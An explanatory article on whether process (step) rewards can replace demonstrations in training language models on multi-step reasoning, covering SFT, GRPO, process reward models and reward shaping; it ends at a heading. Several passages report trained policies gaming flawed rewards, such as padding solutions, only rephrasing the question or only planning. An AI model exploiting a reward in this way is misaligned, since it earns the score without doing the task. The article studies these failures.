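# Whether good step rewards can replace multi-step training data

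## Steps, rewards and demonstrations

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and produces an answer by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general writing (pre-training) and then adapt it to particular work (post-training). For tasks that take several steps, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program, post-training has two main forms. Developers can collect worked solutions and train the model to reproduce them, or they can have the model attempt problems itself and use a reward to determine which attempts become more probable.

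*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a comparison of the two forms, notes that obtaining several good solutions per problem usually requires expensive human work or the output of a frontier model. A reward that scored each step of an attempt accurately enough might remove the need for large collections of worked solutions.

### Imitation and reinforcement

A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, sells 15 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? A worked solution to this problem has three steps: 4 × 6 = 24 rolls, 24 − 15 = 9 left over, 9 ÷ 3 = 3 bags. Such a solution is called a demonstration when a developer trains a model to imitate it. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for any rule that chooses the next action, which here is the next token.

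Imitation usually goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{e})}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{e}_t \mid x,\, y^{e}_{<t}\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y^{e}_t$ is token number $t$ of the demonstration, $y^{e}_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable numbers $\theta$. At each position the policy receives the demonstration up to that point and incurs a penalty that grows with the improbability it gave to the next token. If it gives "24" a probability of 0.25 after "4 × 6 =", the penalty is about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9 the penalty is about 0.11. Every token has its own target, so the training signal is as fine-grained as it could be.

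The policy practises only on openings taken from demonstrations, but in use it continues its own text, and one mistake may take it to a point that no demonstration covers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, connect this with behaviour cloning, the older practice of training a machine to copy an expert's actions, where small errors compound in the same way. *RASFT* (2026) points out that a demonstration is also only one route to the answer. A policy that divides first (24 ÷ 3 = 8 bags' worth baked, 15 ÷ 3 = 5 sold, 3 left) solves the baker problem but still incurs the penalty.

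In reinforcement learning the policy produces complete attempts of its own, known as rollouts, and training maximises their expected reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

Imitation and reinforcement learning are closely related in theory. Jiang and colleagues rewrite imitation as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, which is 1 for a rollout that reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 for any other, divided by the probability that the policy gave to the demonstration. Because of this division, a solution that the policy would produce once in a million samples gets a weight of a million, which cancels its rarity, so imitation can teach text that the policy practically never produces. An ordinary reward has no such factor, so however accurate it is, it can't reinforce a solution until the policy samples it.

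Strong models do produce samples that earn a reward, at least on some problems. The best-known run without any demonstrations in post-training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Starting from a pre-trained model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward was based on the final answer and the layout of the response, not on individual steps, so the run is evidence about reinforcement learning in general and doesn't show what step rewards would add.

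### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. For the baker problem, it is 1 if the answer is 3 bags and 0 otherwise, which a few lines of code can compute. A verifier is any program or model that accepts or rejects an answer or a step. As *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, training with an outcome reward strengthens any line of reasoning that reaches a correct answer. This includes bad reasoning that reaches it by luck.

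A step reward, also known as a process reward or dense reward, attaches to one unit of the solution: a line of working, a search query, a click. A calculator could supply step rewards for the baker problem. For most reasoning no such program exists, and developers train a second model to do the scoring, a process reward model or PRM. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, put the contrast in two formulas. An outcome reward model computes $r = R_\theta(p, \tau)$, one number for a problem $p$ and a whole solution $\tau$. A process reward model computes

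$$r_i = R_\theta(p,\, \tau_{1:i-1},\, \tau_i)$$

one number for step $i$, given the problem and the steps before it. What counts as a step is up to the developer. Liu and colleagues list schemes that score single tokens, schemes that merge neighbouring lines, and one that cuts the text according to the model's confidence.

### Credit assignment

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps in a rollout made it succeed or fail. This is easy for a three-line sum but harder for long rollouts. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports lengths of about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem, more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, and often 100,000 or more for agents (models that act through tools over many turns). In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, an agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout,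 with a single reward at the end.

The most widely discussed training method for this setting makes no attempt to divide that reward within a rollout. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and scores each rollout against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

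$A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, which measures how much better it did than the policy's average. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout's tokens and a negative one lowers it, within limits on how far the policy may move in one update. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict the average, while GRPO calculates it from the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the baker problem.

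| Rollout | Working | Outcome reward | GRPO advantage, every token | Advantage of steps 1, 2 and 3 with step scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 9; 9 ÷ 3 = 3 bags | 1 | +1 | +2, +2, +2 |
| B | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 11; 11 rolls fill 3 bags | 1 | +1 | +2, 0, 0 |
| C | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 9; 9 − 3 = 6 bags | 0 | −1 | 0, 0, −2 |
| D | 4 × 6 = 20; 20 − 15 = 5; 5 rolls fill 1 bag | 0 | −1 | −2, −2, −2 |

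Two of the four answers are correct, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Rollouts A and B get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, while C and D get −1. Each number applies to every token of its rollout. Training therefore reinforces the false subtraction in B as much as the correct one in A, and it penalizes the two correct steps in C as much as the mistake that follows them.

The size of a rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58. If all four are correct, or none are, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal, even if the reasoning in the rollouts differs widely. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by ranking the rollouts in such groups through head-to-head comparisons of their reasoning. *Olmo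 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes a simpler remedy, which is to discard these groups.

Every token in a single rollout gets the same credit, but across a group, GRPO grades shared openings by how the rollouts that contain them turned out. Rollouts A, B and C all open with 4 × 6 = 24. If the tokens are identical, the three credits for that opening (+1, +1, −1) average +1/3, while the faulty opening of D gets −1. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that a common variant of GRPO is equivalent to training with step rewards of this kind. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in groups of six rollouts, openings overlapped in all but twelve of 6,700 groups.

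With only four rollouts, this hidden step reward depends mostly on luck. The correct subtraction, 24 − 15 = 9, gets +1 from A and −1 from C, which cancel. The incorrect one gets +1 from B, so this group pushes the policy towards the wrong arithmetic. Training on many more groups should correct this, since rollouts that reach 9 ought to succeed more often than rollouts that reach 11, but that requires many more rollouts.

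An explicit step reward addresses the problem directly. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on agents that operate software through its screen, keeps the GRPO advantage and adds the step's own score, standardised over all steps in the group and multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. The last column of the table applies this method with $\alpha = 1$, giving each step 1 point if it is sound and 0 from the first error onwards. With this reward, the correct subtraction gains (+2 from A, 0 from C) and the false one does not. *DeepSeekMath* instead sets a token's advantage to the sum of the standardised scores of its own step and all later ones. Zhang treats process reward models as one method of credit assignment among several.

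All this presupposes that the step scores are right.

### Four kinds of training data

"Training data" can mean at least four things, and a method can save one while spending another.

Problems come first, meaning the questions and whatever a verifier needs to check the answers. The mathematics part of *DeepSeek-R1*'s reinforcement-learning data has 26,000 problems, each with a reference answer. DeepSeek-AI left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

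Training usually uses far more demonstrations than reinforcement-learning problems. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* trained on about 2.27 million demonstrations but only roughly 100,000 reinforcement-learning problems. Humans wrote hardly any of the demonstrations. Their reasoning came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). More demonstrations do not always help. Further training on solutions from another strong model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse, which its developers took as a sign that it had little left to gain from imitation.

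Step labels are judgements of single steps, used to train process reward models. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gathered 800,000 of them for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, one origin of this debate.

The last kind is text that the policy generates during training. People often leave it out of the count because nobody has to collect it, but the amounts are large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates with 32 problems each and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The length limit for each rollout rose to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 rollouts each, or about 9.2 million rollouts for one pass.

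*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a small experiment that ran GRPO on 7,473 grade-school problems with no demonstrations. After 40,000 steps of 8 rollouts each, or about 320,000 rollouts, the solutions were still badly formatted. The researchers then wrote fifty demonstrations that taught only the form of a solution, and trained the model on them before continuing. Fifty demonstrations is very little data to collect, but 320,000 rollouts had not made them unnecessary.

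Developers can also use model-generated text as demonstrations. Training for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, began with thousands of demonstrations made from R1-Zero's correct rollouts, which a model and human annotators had rewritten for readability. Later, its developers sampled more solutions from a partly trained version, kept the correct ones, and assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples for another round of imitation, plus 200,000 examples of other kinds. This approach required far fewer human-written demonstrations, but hardly fewer demonstrations in total.

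Even the number of demonstrations per problem can change which method does better. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* used a collection with an average of 23 solutions to each problem. When imitation used one solution per problem, reinforcement learning had higher first-try accuracy. When imitation used all the solutions to the same problems, it was more likely than reinforcement learning to succeed at least once in 8 or 32 tries.

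### The claim as an argument

The claim that good step rewards can replace demonstrations rests on four premises.

1. The policy sometimes produces the right steps.
2. The step reward recognises them.
3. The recognition survives optimisation.
4. The whole costs less than collecting demonstrations.

The first premise is about the policy and the problems, so improving the reward cannot make it true by itself. At least one rollout has to contain 24 − 15 = 9 before any reward can favour that step. The second premise is about how the reward scores the rollouts the policy produces today. The reward must score the 9 in rollout A above the 11 in rollout B, even when B ends in the right answer.

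The third premise is easy to confuse with the second because both seem to be about accuracy. The second requires the reward to be accurate on the current policy's rollouts, and the third requires it to stay accurate on the new rollouts that training produces. Training moves the policy toward whatever scores well, whether or not the reasoning is sound. People may disagree about whether a step reward is "good" because some have only the second premise in mind and others are thinking of the third.

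If the first three premises hold, training without demonstrations works. The fourth determines whether it is worth doing, which depends on what each method requires. Training on demonstrations requires people or a stronger model to write them. Training with step rewards requires step labels, a trained process reward model, millions of rollouts, and a score for every step in those rollouts. Both methods also require a set of problems.

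## What a step reward can measure

The second premise, that the reward is higher for the right steps, depends on what makes a step right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a process reward model as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct". A step can be one without the other, and there are two common ways to measure usefulness, so "step reward" can refer to any of three quantities.

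Correctness is whether a step is true and follows from the text before it. Value is the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer if a particular policy continues it. Advantage is the change in value that a step causes. If $s_t$ is the problem plus the first $t$ steps, and $\mu$ is the policy that does the continuing, then

$$V^\mu(s_t) = \Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid s_t,\, \mu), \qquad A^\mu_t = V^\mu(s_t) - V^\mu(s_{t-1})$$

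GRPO's advantage compares a whole rollout with the others in its group, while this advantage compares the value before and after a single step. Many papers call the value after a step its Q-value, and the rule that assigns these values a Q-function.

Correctness depends only on the text, but value and advantage also depend on the policy, so they can change during training even when the text stays the same.

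### True steps that don't help and false steps that do

Suppose a policy solving the baker problem (24 rolls, 15 sold, the rest packed in bags of 3) has written 4 × 6 = 24 and now has a 0.60 chance of reaching the right answer. The table lists five possible next steps, with invented values.

| Next step | True? | Value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 − 15 = 9 | yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
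| 24 is an even number | yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3x + 15 = 24, where x is the number of bags | yes | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 24 − 15 = 11 | no | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 24 − 15 = 8, but check this by adding | no | 0.75 | +0.15 |

The remark that 24 is even is true but useless, and a reward for correctness scores it as highly as the subtraction. The equation is also true, but writing it lowers the chance of success because this policy is poor at algebra. The same line might help a policy that is better at algebra. The false result 11 does little harm here because 11 rolls fill three bags, just as 9 do. The false result 8 would lead to two bags, but the policy has also written a reminder to check, and it usually corrects the mistake.

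A developer who wants valid reasoning should not reward the 11. If only right answers matter, rewarding it does no harm on this problem, although the same bad arithmetic will fail on others. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards should favor usefulness to the final result over correctness, because a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to discovering an answer.

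The name "process reward model" often doesn't make clear which quantity a model predicts. The human raters for *Let's Verify Step by Step* judged correctness. The usual automatic method samples $N$ continuations from a point in a solution and counts the $K$ that reach the right answer. Training on the ratio $K/N$, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes as standard, produces a model that predicts value.

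*SCAN* (2025) converts the same count into a yes-or-no label, marking a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, even the equation in the table, which has a value of 0.40, would be marked correct 98% of the time, and so would both false subtractions. The paper warns that such labels measure what the continuing model can achieve from a step, not whether the step is correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) measures the two separately, with one label from a language model's judgement of the step and another from the share of successful continuations.

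### Adding up the scores

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of the rewards in a rollout, so how they combine matters as much as what each one measures. For example, in a four-step solution that ends in a wrong answer, the policy's chance of success might start at 0.50 and then change as follows.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the step | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.00 | +1.38 |
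| Advantage of the step | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

The values of this failed four-step solution add up to +1.38, while a correct one-step solution gets 1.00, so maximising summed values would favour the failure. The advantages add up to −0.50 and show that step 3 caused most of the drop in value. Any correct solution to the same problem would total +0.50, however many steps it took, because its value would rise from 0.50 to 1.

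Summed values also reward padding. If the policy restates the question after step 1, its chance of success stays at 0.60, so each restatement adds another 0.60 to the summed values and nothing to the summed advantages. Correctness scores have the same weakness if every true step earns a positive reward, even a useless one. The formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has the opposite bias, because it sets the reward to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This is never above zero, so an extra step cannot raise the total.

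*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a real rollout in which summing reasonable step scores gave misleading credit. The policy was rotating a complex number and got the wrong result in nine steps, three that planned the work and six that carried it out. The process reward model gave the incorrect steps negative scores, as it should. But when the credit for a step is its own score plus all later ones, the three planning steps get +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six working steps get negative credit. Training on this credit makes planning more probable and working less probable, until the policy only plans.

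Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Developers already used this rule to choose among finished solutions, scoring each by its worst step. As a training signal, it gives the worst step's score to that step and every earlier one, and zero to the steps after it. Cheng and colleagues use a softened version that gives low scores more weight but still counts the rest. In the same nine-step rollout, all the credits become negative, and the first incorrect step gets the lowest, −0.32.

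Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its minimum step score. With the values from the table, the failing solution scores 0.00 however often it restates the question. But taking the minimum favours solutions with few steps, because removing a step can raise the minimum but never lower it. And if the step scores measure correctness, a corrected mistake counts as much as an uncorrected one. A policy that writes 24 − 15 = 8, checks the result and corrects it to 9 still gets the score of the step where it wrote 8.

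### Reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language models. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

An unsafe reward can favour an agent that never reaches its goal. Klassen (2016), a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. Going forward and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so a bicycle that does this forever collects more than one that arrives. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal and not punished for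 driving away, went round in circles of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball.

The remedy is to charge for moving away as much as the learner earns for moving closer. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the extra reward for a step is the change in potential. Over a rollout of $T$ steps these changes form a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

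$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If all endings have a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for every attempt at the same problem, so adding it can't change which attempt is best. The bicycle now gains 3 points going forward and loses 3 coming back, so it ends the round trip down the usual 2 points.

The general version multiplies the new potential by a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, so the extra reward is $\gamma\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$. Klassen's proof works one decision at a time. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward a learner can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes this to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the ranking of the actions stays the same. The equation holds for any policy, so shaping preserves nearly optimal policies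 as well as the best one.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of extra reward is safe in general, apart from rescaling the original reward. Another kind may still be safe in an environment with special properties.

A potential does not have to be accurate to be safe. If a faulty estimate put the value after step 2 of the failing solution at 0.95 instead of 0.58, the four advantages would be +0.10, +0.35, −0.75 and −0.20. Step 2 would get credit it doesn't deserve and step 3 too much blame, but the total would still be −0.50. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. An inaccurate potential therefore acts like a bad first guess, which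 can delay learning but can be corrected by further experience.

### Why advantages are safe and values are not

Suppose the potential is the value under some fixed policy $\mu$. A finished solution has a value of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the endings no longer share one potential. This is harmless because the difference between them is the outcome reward. The advantages of all the steps add up to the outcome reward minus the starting value, which is the same for every attempt at a problem. Maximising this sum is therefore equivalent to maximising the number of correct answers.

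Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove this more generally, including for environments that respond at random. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ is the expected total of the advantages, then

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J_r(\pi) - J_r(\mu)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the same policy is best under both rewards. This holds for any $\mu$, even a poor one.

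It does not hold for Q-functions, as Jia and colleagues prove with a two-step counterexample. In exam terms, a question has two methods. Method B earns 1 mark if the student finishes well and 0 if not. Method C earns 2/3 if the student finishes well and 1/2 if not. The reference policy $\mu$ always picks B and would finish badly with either method, so under $\mu$ the opening of B has a value of 0 and the opening of C has a value of 1/2.

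| Route | True mark | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method B, finished well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Method C, finished well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A student who maximises summed Q-values chooses C and loses a third of a mark. The sum counts C's promising opening twice, once on its own and once as part of the final result. Advantages subtract what the student had already gained, so their totals match the true marks. Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using an estimated Q-function as the reward is theoretically incorrect. The error comes from adding or comparing Q-values from different points in a solution. For alternative next steps from the same point, Q-values and advantages differ by a constant, so they rank the steps the same way.

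The conditions of the theorem on advantages are met only approximately in practice, because a real reward model only approximates the advantage and the trained policy only approximately maximises the reward. Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss. The part due to the reward model grows with the number of steps, the model's average error, and a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the largest ratio of how often any policy might take a step to how often that step occurs in the data used to measure the error.

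For text, the coefficient can be enormous. Each point in a solution includes everything written before it, so, as Jia and colleagues remark about token-by-token generation, covering the steps becomes about as hard as covering complete solutions. A model that predicts advantages directly also loses the protection that shaping gives to an inaccurate potential, because its errors need not cancel. The result is strong for exact advantages and weak for learned ones. (The paper's main theorem, on how much data learning from outcomes requires, is a separate result.)

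The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning. If $\mu$ fails from every point, every partial solution has a value of 0, and the only nonzero advantage is the +1 for a final step that gives the right answer. If $\mu$ succeeds from every point, every partial solution has a value of 1, and the only nonzero advantage is the −1 for a final step that gives the wrong answer. Both step rewards are optimal in the sense of the theorem, but they are equivalent to outcome rewards.

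### Progress as another policy would measure it

Setlur and colleagues take up the choice of $\mu$, which they call the prover. They call an increase in the prover's chance of success "progress", and they train process advantage verifiers to predict it. Their training formula gives step $a$ at point $s$ the credit

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover's assessment. The first part comes from the outcome reward and the second from the step reward.

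Using the policy itself as the prover adds no new information. If $\mu = \pi$, the credit becomes $(1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha V^\pi(s)$. The last term is the same for every next step, so it doesn't affect which step training favours, and the remaining term is the outcome signal multiplied by a constant. Values under the policy can still improve credit assignment in practice. VinePPO, a method described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), estimates them by averaging fresh rollouts from the current policy, which avoids the bias of a learned value network.

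A prover much stronger or much weaker than the policy is a poor basis for step rewards, because most of its advantages are close to zero. A very strong prover is as likely to succeed after the policy restates the question as before, and nearly as likely after a mistake. A very weak prover fails from almost any step. Using the strong prover's Q-value as the reward is worse, because every step then scores close to 1, including the useless ones. Setlur and colleagues found that policies trained this way only rephrased the question.

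One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, this "best-of-$K$" prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. A step that raises $q$ from 0.10 to 0.20 therefore raises the prover's success probability from $1-0.9^K$ to $1-0.8^K$.

| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Advantage |
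|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | +0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

Best-of-4 makes the step stand out most. It was also the best choice when Setlur and colleagues used the verifiers to guide a search for solutions. They prove that a good prover's advantages must vary enough to separate the steps the policy takes, and must not conflict too strongly with the policy's own advantages. A prover weaker than the policy can meet both conditions.

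The second condition is necessary because the formula is not pure shaping. It credits each step only with its own advantage. If it also included the advantages of later steps, the sum would telescope to the outcome minus the prover's value at $s$, and the prover would again have no effect on which step training favours. Setlur and colleagues get faster learning by leaving those advantages out, but they lose some of the full sum's protection against a prover that misjudges which steps help this policy. Such a prover can pull training in the wrong direction.

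The paper's results were among the first to show a large benefit from step rewards in reinforcement learning. Earlier automatic process reward models, the paper reports, had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%. The experiments used Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, on the MATH collection of competition problems. For models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding the step reward to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone, and training reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both sizes, which supports the claim that a weaker prover can help.

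In search, where a program keeps and extends the most promising partial solutions, using the verifiers gave over 8% higher accuracy than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions. The models trained with reinforcement learning were small even for 2024, and they had already been fine-tuned on supervised data and then on their own correct solutions. The gains were therefore in addition to what the models had learned by imitation.

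### Learning from past successes

A prover has to attempt the problem again from many points in each solution. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, published in June 2026, avoid this by using the record of earlier rollouts. Their reward for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ is

$$r_t(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log \frac{w_t^+(s,a)}{w_t^-(s,a)}\right)$$

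Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward, $w_t^+$ is the share of successful rollouts that took this action in this state at step $t$, and $w_t^-$ is the share of failed rollouts that did. The clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In most tasks, rollouts rarely share exactly the same state and action, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the steps of successful rollouts from those of failed ones, and use its odds as the ratio.

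This reward is closely related to value, because the logarithm equals, by Bayes's rule, the log-odds of success after the step minus the log-odds of success overall. For the failing four-step solution, with an overall success rate of 0.50 and $\beta = 2$, the four scores are +0.41, +0.32, −1.39 and −2. They add up to −2.66, whereas the values for the same solution added up to +1.38.

The scores are not changes in a potential, so the telescoping argument does not apply to them. Tsao and colleagues rely instead on special properties of the environment, which the converse theorem of 1999 allows. They assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that a rollout either succeeds or fails. If success can't be reached from a state, no successful rollout has passed through it, so that state and every state after it get the minimum score. All other states score at least the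 minimum, and reaching the goal adds 1. The best policy therefore always succeeds when success is possible.

This guarantee is narrower than the one for shaping because it covers only the policy that maximises the reward perfectly. An action missing from the record gets the minimum score, so during training a rollout that follows recorded steps but fails at the end can outscore one that succeeds by a new route.

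The evidence so far comes from robots. Tsao and colleagues fine-tuned a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model on four simulated tasks, and it reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, the success rate passed 80% on all three tasks, including two the arm failed to learn from the outcome reward alone. Tsao and colleagues suggest future work on language models. Text meets the assumption that results are predictable, since adding a given step to a given text always produces the same new text.

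The method is a variant of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an imitation technique in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's demonstrations from the policy's attempts. Tsao and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with the policy's own successes. Most of their policies could supply these successes only because they had already learned from demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, the policy for the main set of sixteen simulated tasks succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts, depending on the task. Only one set of experiments started with an untrained policy, which had a success rate of zero. In those experiments, Tsao and colleagues supplied 200 demonstrations, and the new reward did no better than an older imitation method.

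## When step rewards can stand in for demonstrations

A reward can only strengthen steps that the policy samples, so the rest of the argument depends on the first premise, that the policy sometimes samples the right ones. How rare those steps can be before training fails depends on the kind of reward.

### How often a group provides a signal

If each of the $G$ rollouts in a GRPO group succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that they all get the same outcome reward, and so provide no training signal, is

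$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 94% |
| 0.00001 | 99.992% | 99.94% |

At a success rate of 1%, about one in 13 groups of eight rollouts provides a signal, so getting one useful group takes roughly 100 rollouts. Groups of 64 provide a signal more often, but each useful one takes about 135 rollouts. Larger groups therefore do little to offset the rarity of correct answers.

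A step reward can still rank eight failed rollouts if some got further than others. A developer could use the process reward model only for groups where every rollout failed, and the outcome reward everywhere else.

### A solution with five moves

If a solution needs five moves in a fixed order and the policy makes each correct move with probability 0.1, the policy produces the whole solution about once in 100,000 rollouts ($0.1^5$).

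Now add a perfect judge of single moves and let the policy restart from any good partial solution. The policy samples first moves until the judge accepts one, which takes ten attempts on average, and then samples second moves from there. The whole solution takes about 50 samples. In general, if move $i$ has probability $q_i$, the average cost is

$$\prod_i \frac{1}{q_i}\ \text{rollouts without the judge,} \qquad \sum_i \frac{1}{q_i}\ \text{single moves with it.}$$

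If one of the five moves has a probability of only 0.001, the totals become 10 million rollouts and 1,040 moves. If one move has a probability of zero, both totals are infinite, and somebody has to show the policy that move. A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "zero" means too rare to appear within the sampling budget.

Ordinary training with step rewards starts every rollout at the beginning of the problem, so it gets this benefit more slowly. At first, only one rollout in 100 contains the first two moves. Once training has made the first move nearly certain, one in ten does, and the policy can learn the rest of the solution one move at a time.

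The example also assumes that the judge recognises a good first move. The usual method, which scores a move by counting successful continuations, would rarely do so here. After a correct first move, this policy finishes the solution once in 10,000 attempts, so eight continuations will almost always fail and the move will score no better than a wrong one. The chance of at least one success in eight rises to 57% only after the fourth correct move. A judge built this way therefore has the same sampling problem as the outcome reward. A person or a stronger model could recognise the early moves, but that knowledge would come from outside the policy, as it does with a demonstration.

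### Habits that a policy lacks

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two open models of the same size on this game, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low scores. After 250 updates, with four rollouts per problem and a reward for correct answers, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

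The researchers traced the gap to four habits: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before any reinforcement learning, and Llama showed them far less often.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved as much as Qwen had, provided the examples included backtracking. Llama stayed at 30 to 35% with two control sets, one with no reasoning and one with placeholder text of matching length.

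Demonstrations that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. The examples evidently gave Llama ways to carry on after a failed attempt, and reinforcement learning with the outcome reward produced the rest of the improvement. During that training, the model primed with all four habits kept checking and backtracking but gradually dropped the other two.

The demonstrations didn't have to be about Countdown either. The researchers rewrote mathematical web pages into two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one nearly free of them. Llama matched Qwen on Countdown after further pre-training on the rich set, while the other set helped little.

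Llama's problem was that it rarely backtracked. Since it did so occasionally, a step reward that favoured backtracking might have amplified the behaviour, but the experiments used only outcome rewards. They also covered only two small models and a game in which checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic.

### What a demonstration teaches

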